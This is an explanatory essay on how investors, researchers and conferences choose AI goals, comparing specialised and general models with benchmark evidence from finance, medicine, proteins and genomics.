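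Bloomberg's team published its paper in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. In *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) ran GPT-4 on the public tests that Bloomberg's team had used and compared the scores.

| Financial test | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about company reports in a conversation | 43.4 | 76.5 |
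| Judging sentiment in financial news | 51 | 86 |
| Judging sentiment about a specific company or topic | 75.1 | 88.1 |
| Classifying commodity headlines | 82.2 | 86.0 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 60.8 | 56.7 |

The question-answering scores are percentages of correct answers. The others are F1 scores, from 0 to 100, which penalise both wrong answers and missed ones. GPT-4 won four of the five comparisons. It led by more than 30 points on sentiment in financial news and on question answering, which involves reasoning with numbers. Li and colleagues suggest that its larger size might explain this. However, much smaller models trained for a single task beat GPT-4 at classifying headlines and finding names.

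The comparison shows that a well-resourced specialised model could lose its lead on most public tests almost immediately, but not that Bloomberg wasted its money. The company also had 12 internal tests, which it considered closer to its intended use, and GPT-4's scores on those are unknown. A bank may also prefer a model whose owner controls the data. And Bloomberg's f was unusually low because its data business had already paid for the archive, just as other markets pay for a general model.

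Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, considered training its own language model. It had more than a billion tokens of digital content and was digitising over 90 years of archives. *ABC Align* (2024) says the ABC decided against it because of the expense and the risk of having to maintain a single model while the field moved so fast, and mentions GPT-4's success against BloombergGPT as partial support for the decision. The broadcaster instead chose methods for adapting whichever general model was best at the time to work with its own data.

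Researchers with far smaller budgets face the same choice. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) discusses ConfliBERT, a language model that political scientists trained on text about conflict. ConfliBERT clearly improved on BERT, the general model then available to them, which was trained on about 3.3 billion tokens of Wikipedia and books. Later general models were trained on much more text, including more specialist vocabulary, so training a model from scratch on one field's text now adds less but is still expensive.

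Specialised models keep their advantage in some fields. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) argues that the choice depends on how much data an organisation has in its field, how different that data is from ordinary web text, and how large and fast the model must be. Financial news is common on the web, so general models were more likely to overtake Bloomberg's model than one trained on, for example, river gauge readings. Investors who apply the lesson of BloombergGPT to every specialised model will reject some that general models aren't about to overtake.

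### The case for the investors' choice

Sharing a fixed cost among many uses is efficient. Suppose a general model costs $500 million and each specialised model costs $25 million. If the general model does each job as well as a specialised model, it is cheaper once it serves more than 20 uses. It can also serve a new use immediately, without anyone having to predict the need years earlier. MedGemma, built on Gemma 3, benefited from this sharing.

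Leading developers now spend much more than $500 million. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A full year at that rate would cost close to $40 billion, enough to pay for 1,600 specialised models at $25 million each. The comparison is unfair to Anthropic, because much of this spending serves paying customers and there are not 1,600 good plans for specialised models that lack only funding. Still, the strength of the argument from shared costs depends on how many uses general models serve well.

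Investors in general models are also paying for a chance at a much larger return. A 5% chance of owning a business worth $1 trillion is worth $50 billion on average, and no billing program or tutoring tool can offer that. Society might gain from the same bet, because a general system that sped up medical research could help patients with diseases that no company is working on, even if its developer wasn't thinking of them.

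That defence depends partly on whether the developers can keep enough of the value they create. Epoch AI argues that free models catch up with leading ones so quickly that it is hard to hold a market advantage without improving the model. Developers of general models therefore also struggle to recover their investment, and they try to solve this by continually building better models. Some of each developer's gains come from taking customers from the others, which rewards its investors but adds nothing for society.

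Investors have overestimated companies' share of the benefits from new technology before. American technology companies gained about $6 trillion in value in the late 1990s. Nordhaus calculated that this rise would have made sense if they could keep 90% of the benefits of a surge in productivity. By his own estimate of what innovators keep, it should have been about $400 billion, NBER reports. He suggested that this mistake may have contributed to the stock market bubble. But when investors overestimate their share, they lose money while the public may keep a useful technology at a low price. This would harm neglected uses only if the money, chips or engineers would otherwise have gone to them.

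### The case that profit misdirects innovation

Economists' more general theory of this problem, directed technical change, is about which kinds of inventions a market rewards. *Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) models two technologies that can partly replace each other, such as preventing a disease and curing it. Scientists choose which one to work on and profit from selling what they invent, so more of them choose the technology with the larger market or the higher markup (the amount by which price exceeds the cost of producing one more unit). Past discoveries can also make new ones in the same field easier, so an early advantage may grow.

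The market's choice differs from the socially best one for two measurable reasons. Some effects, such as the damage from carbon emissions, don't appear in prices. A higher markup also attracts research even when the product does no more good. Acemoglu gives the example of Yervoy, a melanoma drug that extended life by about four months and that its maker priced at $120,000 for a course of four doses.

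He then estimated the size of the distortion in health care. Using accounts of listed American companies, he found average markups of 46% for companies in prevention and 170% for those selling cures. Given these markups, the socially best ratio of curative to preventive technology was only 43% to 45% of the market's ratio. The loss to society was equivalent to 5% or 6% of health-care consumption. He classed makers of diagnostic tests as preventive, so an AI screening tool would probably be in the less profitable group.

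For medical research, across 279 diseases and 193 countries, a 1% increase in a disease's burden in a country was associated with only about 0.11% more research on it in the long run. Acemoglu also cites a finding from his work with Jacob Moscona, Karthik Sastry and Heidi Williams that medical research worldwide responds to the disease burden of rich countries but not to that of poor ones. Similarly, plant breeders develop crops to resist the pests of the United States and other Western countries. Moscona and Sastry estimate that directing this work better towards poorer countries could raise world farm output by about 58%.

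These estimates cover medicine and farming in general, and none measures AI investment. The markup figures are also rough, because many companies sell both preventive and curative products and don't separate the two in their accounts. Acemoglu calls his results suggestive and advises ample caution.

He also considers three objections. The first is that governments would choose worse than markets. He accepts that they are bad at picking winning technologies, so he concentrates on distortions that officials could measure without knowing which technology will succeed. To set a carbon price, for instance, they must estimate the damage from emissions but need not predict whether batteries will succeed. The second objection is that too little innovation overall is the more serious problem. He replies that this depends on the size of each effect, and offers his estimates as a start. The third is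 that interest groups would capture any policy to redirect research. He has no complete answer to this and leaves it for further work.

The first reply works better for carbon than for the screening tool. The tool's social value depends on how many patients it would find, whether clinics could treat them and how much a year of healthy life is worth. An official would have to estimate all three before knowing how large the market's mistake was. The mistake could easily be large, as in the example, but it would be harder to prove than the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide.

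### Specialised companies that do raise money

Specialised medical companies can raise money, so investors don't simply prefer general models. Health attracted about 9% of classified AI investment in 2025, and the drug designer Isomorphic Labs raised more than $1 billion in one round in 2026.

The entry model can explain this through appropriability, the share of a product's value that its seller can capture. A drug company sells a molecule, and a patent protects it even if a general model later designs molecules just as well. Being overtaken therefore threatens the company's software much more than its product. A tutoring company sells the software itself and has no such protection. Its customers may be schools with fixed budgets, or pupils who already have a free chatbot. Either a low share of the value or the fear of general models could explain the small investment in educational technology,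 and the two explanations can't be distinguished from the investment figures.

Hospital software lies between these cases. It has no patented molecule, but a company that has passed clinical tests and connected its product to a hospital's records has already paid an adaptation cost (c) that any rival must also pay. A high c keeps companies out of poor markets, but it can protect companies already in rich ones.

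Tuberculosis mostly affects poor people, so the simple calculation predicts few or no screening products, yet WHO has approved six. Donors may have paid part of the cost, or companies may have spread it over chest X-ray products that they also sell to wealthy hospitals. Either explanation fits the entry conditions, but both imply that a product's appropriable share depends on who is buying and what else the maker can sell, not only on the disease.

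Well-funded drug companies are therefore weak evidence that investors choose well for society. They show that investors will pay for specialised AI when its maker can keep enough of the value, which both defenders and critics of the market would expect. Deciding between the two views would require AI investment figures broken down by disease. Medical research generally responds only weakly to disease burden, which supports the critics.

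## How researchers and laboratories choose their goals

Investors judge AI projects by expected revenue, but most university researchers' careers depend on publications, citations and the jobs that these bring. A problem can therefore stay neglected because work on it gets too little professional credit. A doctoral student in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples, might want to help an agriculture ministry map its country's crops from satellite images. She would probably find it harder to choose a test for her model, persuade reviewers and get a job than a classmate who works on general methods.

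### Choosing a problem and a test

Rolnick, Aspuru-Guzik and colleagues (2024), in *Application-Driven Innovation in Machine Learning*, call the classmate's work methods-driven. Methods-driven researchers design an algorithm to work on as many problems as possible and test it on well-known benchmarks using a few standard measures, usually including accuracy. They tend to assume that more data is better and to care less about where it came from. Application-driven researchers start from a real problem and decide what counts as success with the people who will use the result. They often have less data and make up for it with knowledge of the field, such as the physical laws that a forecast must obey.

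Methods researchers see mapping land and identifying animals in photographs as the same task, image classification. But a single accuracy score is not enough for the people who use the results. A ministry that has to process a whole country on modest computers also cares how much computation each image takes, and ecologists need to know how uncertain each identification is before they use it in a population model.

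The usual practice of picking test examples at random can also mislead. Neighbouring fields look alike, so a model will do better on a field next to one from its training data than on a field in a district absent from that data. The student should therefore test the model on whole districts kept out of training. Her score will probably be lower than a less careful rival's, but more useful to the ministry.

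Standard benchmarks save researchers a great deal of work. In 2023 researchers cited three of them 26,000 times: the photograph collections ImageNet and MS COCO, and OpenAI Gym, a set of simulated tasks for programs that learn by trial and error. A student who uses one of these can download it in an afternoon, while a student who works on crops may have to collect records before she can train a model.

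Complaints about this habit predate the current boom. *Machine Learning that Matters* (Wagstaff, 2012) surveyed 152 papers from the 2011 edition of ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Of the 148 papers with experiments, 34 used only artificial data or datasets from the public UCI archive. Only one of the 148 interpreted its results in the context of the field the data came from. Researchers had competed for years to classify the archive's irises and mushrooms, apparently without affecting botany or mycology. Wagstaff pointed out that the meaning of a score depends on the task. An accuracy of 80% might satisfy a botanist sorting irises, but someone deciding whether to eat a mushroom would want at least 99%.

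Wagstaff blamed publishing incentives. A useful project requires researchers to frame a problem and collect data, then develop and test an algorithm, then interpret the results and persuade people to use them. Reviewers generally treated only the work on the algorithm as publishable. As an alternative, Wagstaff proposed six "Impact Challenges", which included saving a life through a recommended diagnosis, saving $100 million through better decisions and raising one country's Human Development Index by 10%. None of them required a new algorithm or a system that outperformed people. The survey is solid evidence of what ICML published in 2011. Wagstaff's explanation is an argument, though it fits the survey's numbers well.

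### Getting past the reviewers

Suppose the student's model works and she submits it to a leading conference such as ICML or NeurIPS. Rolnick and colleagues describe four objections she is likely to meet. Reviewers ask for results on a benchmark they know, even though there is no reason to expect a model designed for satellite images to excel at everyday photographs. They say the work has limited applicability, and sometimes dismiss all of agriculture or healthcare as a niche. They may find her method too simple even if it beats more complicated ones, although the ministry may be able to run it only because it is simple. Or they say it isn't innovative because it combines known techniques, even though the combination is new. Rolnick and colleagues add that reviewers surprisingly often doubt a method because its results are good, assuming that somebody would already have tried it if it worked.

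The way conferences assign reviewers makes this worse. They match papers to reviewers partly by keywords, and words such as "forests" and "energy" also have technical meanings in machine learning. A paper about deforestation could easily go to an expert on random forests, a type of algorithm.

Rolnick and the other ten researchers are writing from experience and don't count rejected papers. Authors in every field complain about reviewers, so we can't tell from their account how much harder it is to publish applied work. They also accept that some applied papers belong elsewhere, such as those that only apply an existing technique to a narrow problem. A fair test would compare acceptance rates for applied and methods papers of equal quality, but the two sides disagree about what quality is.

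Some conferences have added requirements and categories for papers since Wagstaff's survey. In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring authors to describe the broader impact of their research on society and to disclose financial conflicts of interest, according to *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020). *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), which analyzes the impact statements, cites a checklist that NeurIPS introduced for papers in 2021. NeurIPS has since opened a track for datasets and benchmarks, and AAAI, a general AI conference, has one for social impact. By 2025 ICML had a category called "Application-Driven Machine Learning", almost the same words that Rolnick and colleagues had used.

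These changes help most with the first stage of Wagstaff's sequence, because the student can now publish her crop records as a contribution in their own right. They have done less for the last stage. In *Dead Zone of Accountability*, Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025) write that papers in the new application tracks still tend to rely entirely on standard benchmarks. They contrast these papers with the Innovative Applications of Artificial Intelligence conference, which has focused on deployed systems with measurable benefits for over three decades. Rolnick and colleagues worry that separate tracks could isolate applied work, and hope the tracks will eventually be unnecessary.

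### Finding a job

When she applies for jobs, the student will probably have fewer papers than her classmate, because collecting data and working with the ministry took so long. Some of her papers may be in agricultural journals that a computer science department doesn't follow. Rolnick and colleagues say that hiring committees often don't know how to judge such candidates, and that many senior researchers moved into applied work only after they had secured a job and a reputation. They suggest that committees ask for a reference from an expert outside computer science, and that departments employ data engineers to do some of the slow work.

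Stanford HAI reports that 442 people who had completed AI doctorates in the United States and Canada took jobs in industry, academia or government in 2024. Industry hired 288 of them, or 65%, and universities hired 145. Only about nine went into government, although some neglected uses of AI would have to operate in public schools and weather services. Rolnick and colleagues partly blame teaching. They say departments ask students whether they want "academia or industry" and forget the public sector, which has many machine learning jobs in transport, energy and weather.

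However, universities also hired more of these graduates. Academic hires rose from 79 in 2022 to 145 two years later, while industry hires barely changed, from 280 to 288. Industry's share of these jobs therefore fell from its 2022 peak of 77%. An employer's sector also doesn't show what its staff work on. A graduate at a drug company may be designing treatments, while one at a university may be improving chatbots.

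### What influential papers are for

Researchers' justifications for their work are another source of evidence. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They marked every property that the papers' authors presented as desirable, covering more than 3,500 sentences. They also classified how the papers' authors connected their project to a need in society.

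| Connection to a societal need | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| No need mentioned | 68% |
| Need stated, connection not justified | 17% |
| Connection justified to some extent | 11% |
| Connection justified rigorously | 4% |

An earlier version of the analysis, in Birhane's doctoral thesis *Automating Ambiguity* (2021), put the first figure at 71% and the last at 3%, immaterially different from the later version. The classification takes judgement, but two people who independently assessed the same papers agreed substantially (a weighted kappa of 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

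Researchers valued performance in 96% of these papers and generalisation, the ability to work on new data or tasks, in 89%. They valued efficiency in 84%, but only 15% of those papers valued needing few resources, which might help clinics and schools with old computers. More often, researchers wanted efficiency to build larger models, and none of the papers presented evidence that it could help communities with little computing power.

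A paper can be useful to society without mentioning it. Someone who found a faster way to train image models in 2009, for example, may have helped the makers of tuberculosis readers. The study is therefore better evidence of what authors thought would impress reviewers than of how useful their work was, and Birhane and colleagues also interpret it this way. They deliberately chose the most influential papers at two methods-oriented conferences, so their percentages don't describe machine learning as a whole. Since the newest papers date from 2019, the study can't show whether the broader-impact statements of 2020 changed anything.

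Birhane and colleagues also recorded who employed the authors and funded the work. Between 2008–09 and 2018–19, the share of papers with ties to companies nearly doubled to 79%, and the share with ties to the largest technology firms more than tripled to 66%. The share with university ties fell to 81%. Industry papers are cited more than academic ones, so a sample of the most cited papers overstates the corporate share of the field. Still, companies have remained influential, producing over 90% of notable frontier models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI.

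A tie to a company doesn't prove that the topic was chosen by the company, which may have given only a small grant. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* assumes that researchers steer their work towards commercial interests, consciously or not. That is plausible, but counting affiliations can't confirm it.

Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, extended this approach to 226,600 abstracts published between 2013 and 2022. Two of them labelled 1,032 sentences by hand for ten values, including societal implications. The team then built word lists to detect those values automatically. On test sentences, the lists had F1 scores of 71 to 88 out of 100, which is accurate enough to compare fields but not to judge a single paper.

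Abstracts in computer vision emphasised performance, generalisability and novelty. Abstracts in fields that combine computing with another subject, such as computational biology, put less emphasis on novelty and efficiency and more on openness, which includes sharing data and making results reproducible. Similar scientists can evidently work under different norms, so the priorities of the big conferences are not technically necessary. But Jiang and colleagues report no overall figure for societal implications, so their study can't be used to check the 68% figure.

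Asking every author to name a social benefit could backfire, for reasons that Kou and colleagues explain. They argue that nobody holds researchers to account when "social claims", their term for statements about a method's benefits or practical abilities, fail. For instance, researchers have advertised facial recognition as convenient in their papers, while an error in one system led to the false arrest of an American, Robert Williams. Claims also gain authority as later authors repeat them, and can attract funding even if the benefits never appear.

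Kou and colleagues make a moral argument, illustrated with cases, and leave it to future work to trace how particular claims lead to particular harms. They anticipate the objection that predicting social effects is not a machine learning scientist's job, but this objection would be stronger if scientists kept such predictions out of their papers. In Birhane and colleagues' sample, 17% of papers already mentioned a societal need without justifying how the work connected to it, and a rule that only required authors to mention a need would mostly produce more papers like these.

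### The hardware lottery

Computing tools, like reviewers and employers, influence which ideas succeed. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

The available hardware and software held neural networks back for decades. Researchers had invented backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust each connection in a network, by 1963, and reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. But training a network takes an enormous number of multiplications, and ordinary processors of the time handled instructions one after another while data waited for a single channel to memory. The popular programming languages, LISP and Prolog, were also an obstacle because they suited a rival approach in which programmers wrote down knowledge as logical rules.

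Chips designed for video games, which can do many simple calculations at once, revived neural networks. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, other researchers solved the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

Chip designers now build for neural networks, and Hooker worries that this will hold back the methods that might come next. A new chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, and it pays off only if its use lasts more than three years, so designers prefer methods that are already profitable. Capsule networks, an unusual design for recognising images, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on the specialised chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern that chips optimised for Transformers, the design behind most language models, could lead researchers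 to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion.

Hooker's history is persuasive about neural networks, but she admits that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Her argument explains neglected methods better than neglected uses. A tuberculosis reader is a neural network that analyses images, which the popular chips do well, and a simple crop-mapping model may run on an ordinary computer. Both can benefit from chips that companies developed for chatbots. The hardware lottery would matter for a social problem only if the best method for addressing it ran poorly on those chips.

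### Artificial general intelligence as the goal

Many leading laboratories say they are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as a system that can match people across most mental tasks. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that this aim makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals. They describe six "traps", which they think already existed but have become worse because of the focus on AGI.

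In the Illusion of Consensus, people use the same term without noticing that they mean different things by it. Supercharging Bad Science means that vague goals lead to experiments so vague that almost any result can look like support. Presuming Value-Neutrality means treating the choice of which abilities count as intelligence as purely technical. Normalized Exclusion is the habit of setting goals without the people affected, experts from other disciplines or researchers who can't afford large computers.

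The Goal Lottery extends Hooker's idea from methods to aims. It occurs when incentives, circumstances or luck lead researchers to adopt a goal without enough scientific, engineering or social merit. One example Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give is the pursuit of record benchmark scores, which brings money and reputation even when the scores are poor evidence of performance in real use. Another is OpenAI's definition of AGI, which is based on outperforming people at most economically valuable work. They also cite reports that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft set the threshold for AGI at $100 billion in profits.

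A profit threshold excludes most of the value of neglected applications. A screening tool that saved many poor patients would count for nothing if its revenue did not cover its costs. Profit is a poor measure of a scientific field's success, though it might be a sensible target for a company.

Generality Debt takes its name from technical debt, the extra work programmers create for themselves when they take shortcuts. Researchers incur it when they rely on a tool's flexibility to postpone deciding what it is for. "General" can mean that a system performs many tasks, handles data it wasn't trained on or accepts many kinds of input, and authors often don't specify which. Engineers normally test a product under standard operating conditions, but a system meant for every environment has no standard conditions. Developers can instead test it on a broad set of benchmarks, although these may not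 match any particular user's needs.

Someone eventually has to do this postponed work, and for a social use it looks much like the work of adapting a model. A hospital that wants to use a general model to read X-rays must still decide which errors are tolerable, find local images and test the model on them. Some of this work might have been cheaper if the developer had asked those questions earlier. But the developer would have had to ask them about thousands of uses, most of which nobody would ever want, so it makes sense to postpone some of the work.

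Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers describe their goals much more specifically, pursue many goals by many routes (for instance by dividing computing power more evenly among them), and involve more communities and disciplines in choosing those goals. The second recommendation is the hardest to follow, because companies own most of the computing power and the paper is addressed to researchers.

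They cite a large body of research, but they argue for their main claim, that AGI makes the traps worse, without measuring the effect. At least one of the problems predates the current enthusiasm for AGI. In 2011, Wagstaff found researchers chasing scores on datasets of irises and mushrooms, when few of them would have described general intelligence as their goal. The student's reviewers would probably still ask for ImageNet results even if conferences stopped using the term AGI.

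### The case for general goals

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider in detail the opposing view that AGI is a good goal and needs only a better definition. They credit Morris and colleagues with a 2023 proposal that separated disagreements over goals, predictions and risks, and suggested defining levels of AGI much as engineers define levels of automation for self-driving cars. They admit they can't rule out a version of the goal that avoids the traps, but reply that a single goal conflicts with their call for many, and that the term AGI attracts hype however carefully researchers define it.

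Supporters of a general goal can also argue that a shared aim coordinates thousands of people who never meet, letting them compare results, reuse each other's software and justify equipment too expensive for any single application. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say that people often pursue AGI because they want a unifying vision, and concede that strong consensus may be crucial for some purposes, such as responding to climate change. Research on methods can also help more projects than applied research does. If the classmate improves a training method that 500 teams use, small gains for each team could add up to more than the student achieves for one ministry.

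The history of AI seems to support the classmate too. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that researchers keep making the mistake of building human knowledge of a problem into their programs. This helped at first in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, but general methods that used growing computing power for search and learning eventually overtook those programs. GPT-4 later beat BloombergGPT on most public financial tests, which fits the pattern.

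Hooker treats Sutton's position as one side of an open debate, and in 2020 she had doubts about relying on scale. She noted that nearly doubling one image model's parameters had improved its accuracy by less than two percentage points, and she compared pursuing human-like intelligence through ever larger networks to building a ladder to the moon. General models have since improved much more than this comparison suggested. Stanford HAI reports that several now match or exceed human baselines on PhD-level science questions and competition mathematics.

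Sutton's examples are real, but he selected them from fields where researchers had a clear measure of success and a growing supply of computing power or data. They show how to solve a defined problem but not which problems to choose, so much of the case for applied research still stands. Whichever method the student uses, she needs records from the districts where the ministry will use her model and a test that reflects the ministry's needs. Applied work can also produce general methods. Rolnick and colleagues cite Fourier Neural Operators, which researchers developed to solve equations for fluid flow and others later used to sharpen climate data and predict the properties of materials.

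The advice conflicts on whether the student should build knowledge of crops and seasons into her model. Rolnick and colleagues recommend doing so when data is scarce, while Sutton's lesson implies that a general method will outperform her model once data and computing power have grown. Computing power will grow without her help, but someone has to collect crop records from a poor country, and her profession has given that work the least credit.

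## Where small specialised models beat general ones, and where they lose

Researchers in biology and medicine have often tested specialised models against general ones, with mixed results. Small specialised models are among the best at predicting what a mutation does to a protein, but the largest general models answer questions about patients better than medical models do. The results also depend on which models the researchers compared. Some compared a medical model with a much larger chatbot, and others compared it with the general model it was built from.

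### What can favour a specialised model

General language models learn mostly from text, but many valuable datasets are not text. A hospital's structured records, for example, are tables of diagnosis codes, dates and laboratory results. A language model can process these tables only after someone converts them into text. It then receives a potassium reading of 5.9 as a few characters among thousands, whereas a specialised model can take the reading as a number.

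Designers can also build what scientists know about a problem into a specialised model. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and related species carry slightly different versions of the same chain. Biologists can line up these versions to see which positions have stayed the same through evolution. A mutation at one of those positions is probably harmful. A model that takes all the aligned versions as input gets this information directly, while a model that takes a single chain must have learned it in training.

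Many decisions require a probability. A clinic with 400 patients and 50 appointments needs to know how likely each patient is to have a disease. Its model is well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk have the disease. Developers can train a task-specific model to produce such probabilities and check them against past patients. A chatbot can also write "20%", but that figure may not match how often the disease occurs.

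Small models are also cheaper to run. To process one token, a language model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the product to a running total, which makes roughly two operations per parameter:

200 million parameters × 2 = 0.4 billion operations

40 billion parameters × 2 = 80 billion operations

The smaller model therefore needs about one two-hundredth of the computation. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up 0.4 gigabytes of memory, which fits on a cheap laptop. The larger one takes up 80 gigabytes, enough to fill the memory of an expensive data-centre chip.

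This estimate can mislead, because some large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, uses about 5 billion of its 120 billion. Models also differ in how many tokens they produce. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) found in *Medmarks* that GLM 4.7, the best freely available model on their main set of medical tests, produced about 2,700 tokens per question, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 produced fewer than 500. With chips at $2 an hour, GLM 4.7 cost more per question than the cheapest of the leading commercial models. Even a 200-fold saving on computation would make little difference to the total costs of a clinic that spends most of its budget on testing and staff training.

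### Proteins and genomes

Small models have their clearest wins in molecular biology. The ProteinGym benchmark measures how well a model's ranking of mutations matches their effects in more than 250 sets of laboratory experiments, with 1 being a perfect match. According to Stanford HAI, MSAPairformer, which uses alignments of related proteins, scores 0.45 with only 111 million parameters. ESM-2, which takes one protein at a time, scores 0.39 with 150 million parameters and 0.41 with 3 billion, so a twentyfold increase in size made little difference.

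Stanford HAI describes MSAPairformer as better than all previous leading methods, but the institute's own chart puts PoET, a 2023 model with 200 million parameters, slightly ahead at 0.47. PoET is also small, so this doesn't undermine the point about size. Profluent's E1 models are a cleaner test because they can run with or without related proteins as extra input. The 150-million-parameter E1 scores 0.47 with that input, while even the 600-million-parameter version scores only 0.42 without it.

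In genomics, GPN-Star, with 200 million parameters, scored 0.75 on a test of predicting the effects of DNA variants, while Evo 2, with 40 billion, scored 0.53. Scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher when a model finds more of the variants that matter with fewer false alarms. But Borzoi and Enformer, which are about as small as GPN-Star, scored only 0.40 and 0.38, so being small is evidently not an advantage in itself. Stanford HAI attributes the difference to training methods and the choice of data. The figures come from GPN-Star's developers, who may have picked tests that suit it.

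Evo 2 is a DNA model, so this comparison was between two domain-specific models, one broader than the other. It doesn't show how a chatbot would do.

Larger models aren't clearly better at predicting protein structures either. One FoldBench test measures how well a model predicts the way a small molecule, such as a drug, attaches to a protein. AlphaFold 3, with 370 million parameters, gets 64.9% right, while SeedFold, released a year later with 923 million, gets 63.1%. Stanford HAI concludes that data limits progress here more than model size does. If so, extra money would help more if spent on laboratory work than on computing.

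### Tables of patient data

Researchers often use gradient boosting to make predictions from tables. The program builds a small decision tree (is the patient over 65? was the last kidney test abnormal?), adds another tree to correct the first one's errors, and repeats this many times. *Reciprocal Co-Training (RCT)* (2026) notes that XGBoost, a gradient-boosting program, and random forests, which average many separately built trees, are frequent baselines in studies of clinical prediction.

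*Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong* (2025) compares models that work from simple counts, such as how often a diagnosis appears in a patient's history, with transformers and language-model pipelines on structured records. It concludes that the count-based models remain strong. That is a more modest claim than saying they are better, but the result is impressive for methods that cost so little to run.

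Language models working alone have done poorly on some tasks with these records. *EHRStruct* (2025) reports their AUROC on four tasks that depend on medical knowledge. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-4.1 scored between 51% and 63%, and Gemini 2.5 between 53% and 62%. On seven tasks that depend only on the data in the record, Gemini 2.5 scored between 36% and 97%.

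OpenAI and Google have since replaced both models, and the newer ones may do much better. The scores also measure the language models against guessing, not against gradient boosting. Still, a hospital with a table of past patients and one outcome to predict has good reason to try gradient boosting first. It runs on an ordinary computer, and the hospital can check its probabilities before anyone relies on them.

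### Questions about individual patients

General models do best at giving advice based on a written description of a patient. For *LiveMedBench*, Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) collected 2,756 cases in English and Chinese from online medical communities where verified doctors had replied. They used language models to turn each doctor's advice into a checklist of about six criteria, with positive weights for useful points and negative weights for dangerous mistakes. A model's score on a case is the total weight of the criteria its answer meets, divided by the highest possible total. Yan and colleagues tested 38 models, including these six.

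| Model | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | General | 39.2% |
| Grok 4.1 | General | 28.3% |
| Baichuan M3 | Medical | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | General | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | General, small | 15.4% |
| MedGemma 27B | Medical, small | 5.9% |

The best general model led the best medical one by almost 14 points, but Yan and colleagues overstate this when they write that general models "consistently outperform" medical ones, because Baichuan M3 beat Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4.1 judged whether answers met the criteria, and its scores correlated only moderately (0.54) with those of two doctors on a sample of 50 cases. It might also favour answers from other OpenAI models, though that probably doesn't explain a score more than six times MedGemma's. OpenAI, Google and xAI, which makes Grok, have all released newer models since the test in February 2026.

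Between 35% and 48% of the leading models' worst answers came from failing to fit the advice to the patient, for example by overlooking another illness. Missing knowledge and invented facts each accounted for at most 8%. This may be why medical training didn't help more, since training on more medical text may do little to help a model fit its advice to the patient.

Doctors can also use a dedicated reference tool instead of an ordinary chatbot. OpenEvidence, which answers questions by searching medical evidence, reports that 40% of American doctors use it, according to Stanford HAI. Its advantage over a chatbot should be access to current sources. Yan and colleagues measured the value of such access by giving models retrieved medical material for cases from January 2026. GPT-5.2's score rose only from 36.8% to 37.2%, while Qwen3-14B's rose from 8.7% to 15.5%. If finished products behave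 the same way, a reference tool built on a weak model would gain a lot from retrieval but could still score lower than a leading chatbot. The experiment did not test OpenEvidence or its competitors.

General chatbots led medical models by even more in a small study of wounds. Xue, Quadri and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma*, tested six models on photographs of 20 real wounds that the models had not seen before. They asked 12 questions about each wound, such as whether it was infected and which dressing to use, and checked the answers against those of wound-care experts. ChatGPT got 72.5% of the 240 answers right and Claude 62.1%. HuluMed, a medical model, got 40.0%, and MedGemma 27B, another medical model, got 17.5%.

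MedGemma's score is so low that it probably reflects something besides medical skill. Five of the 12 questions required a yes or no, so someone who tossed a coin for those and left the rest blank would have averaged about 21%. The researchers marked every hedged or ambiguous answer wrong, and they note that MedGemma 27B often failed to give a direct one. The rule also lowered the score of Claude, which often gave the right treatment but added many qualifications. A doctor might prefer some of those qualifications, so the study is better evidence of which models give usable short answers than of their knowledge of wound care. The researchers used ChatGPT and Claude through their public interfaces in the first half of 2026, and the developers of both have since released stronger models.

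The gap was much smaller for HIV care. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* (Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 63 questions, from basic facts to complex cases with misleading hints. GPT-4o graded the answers from 0 to 5 on several criteria. For reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.03, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.98 and MedGemma 27B 3.87. On the complex cases without misleading hints, MedGemma scored slightly higher than Claude for reasoning. But two other medical models, Med42 and Meditron, scored 3.45 and 3.40, below the 3.68 of Llama 3.3, a general model of the same size. Four doctors checked the grading of only nine answers, and their scores matched GPT-4o's more closely in how they ranked the answers than in exact values. The Gemini and Claude versions tested were already out of date when the journal published the study in August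 2026.

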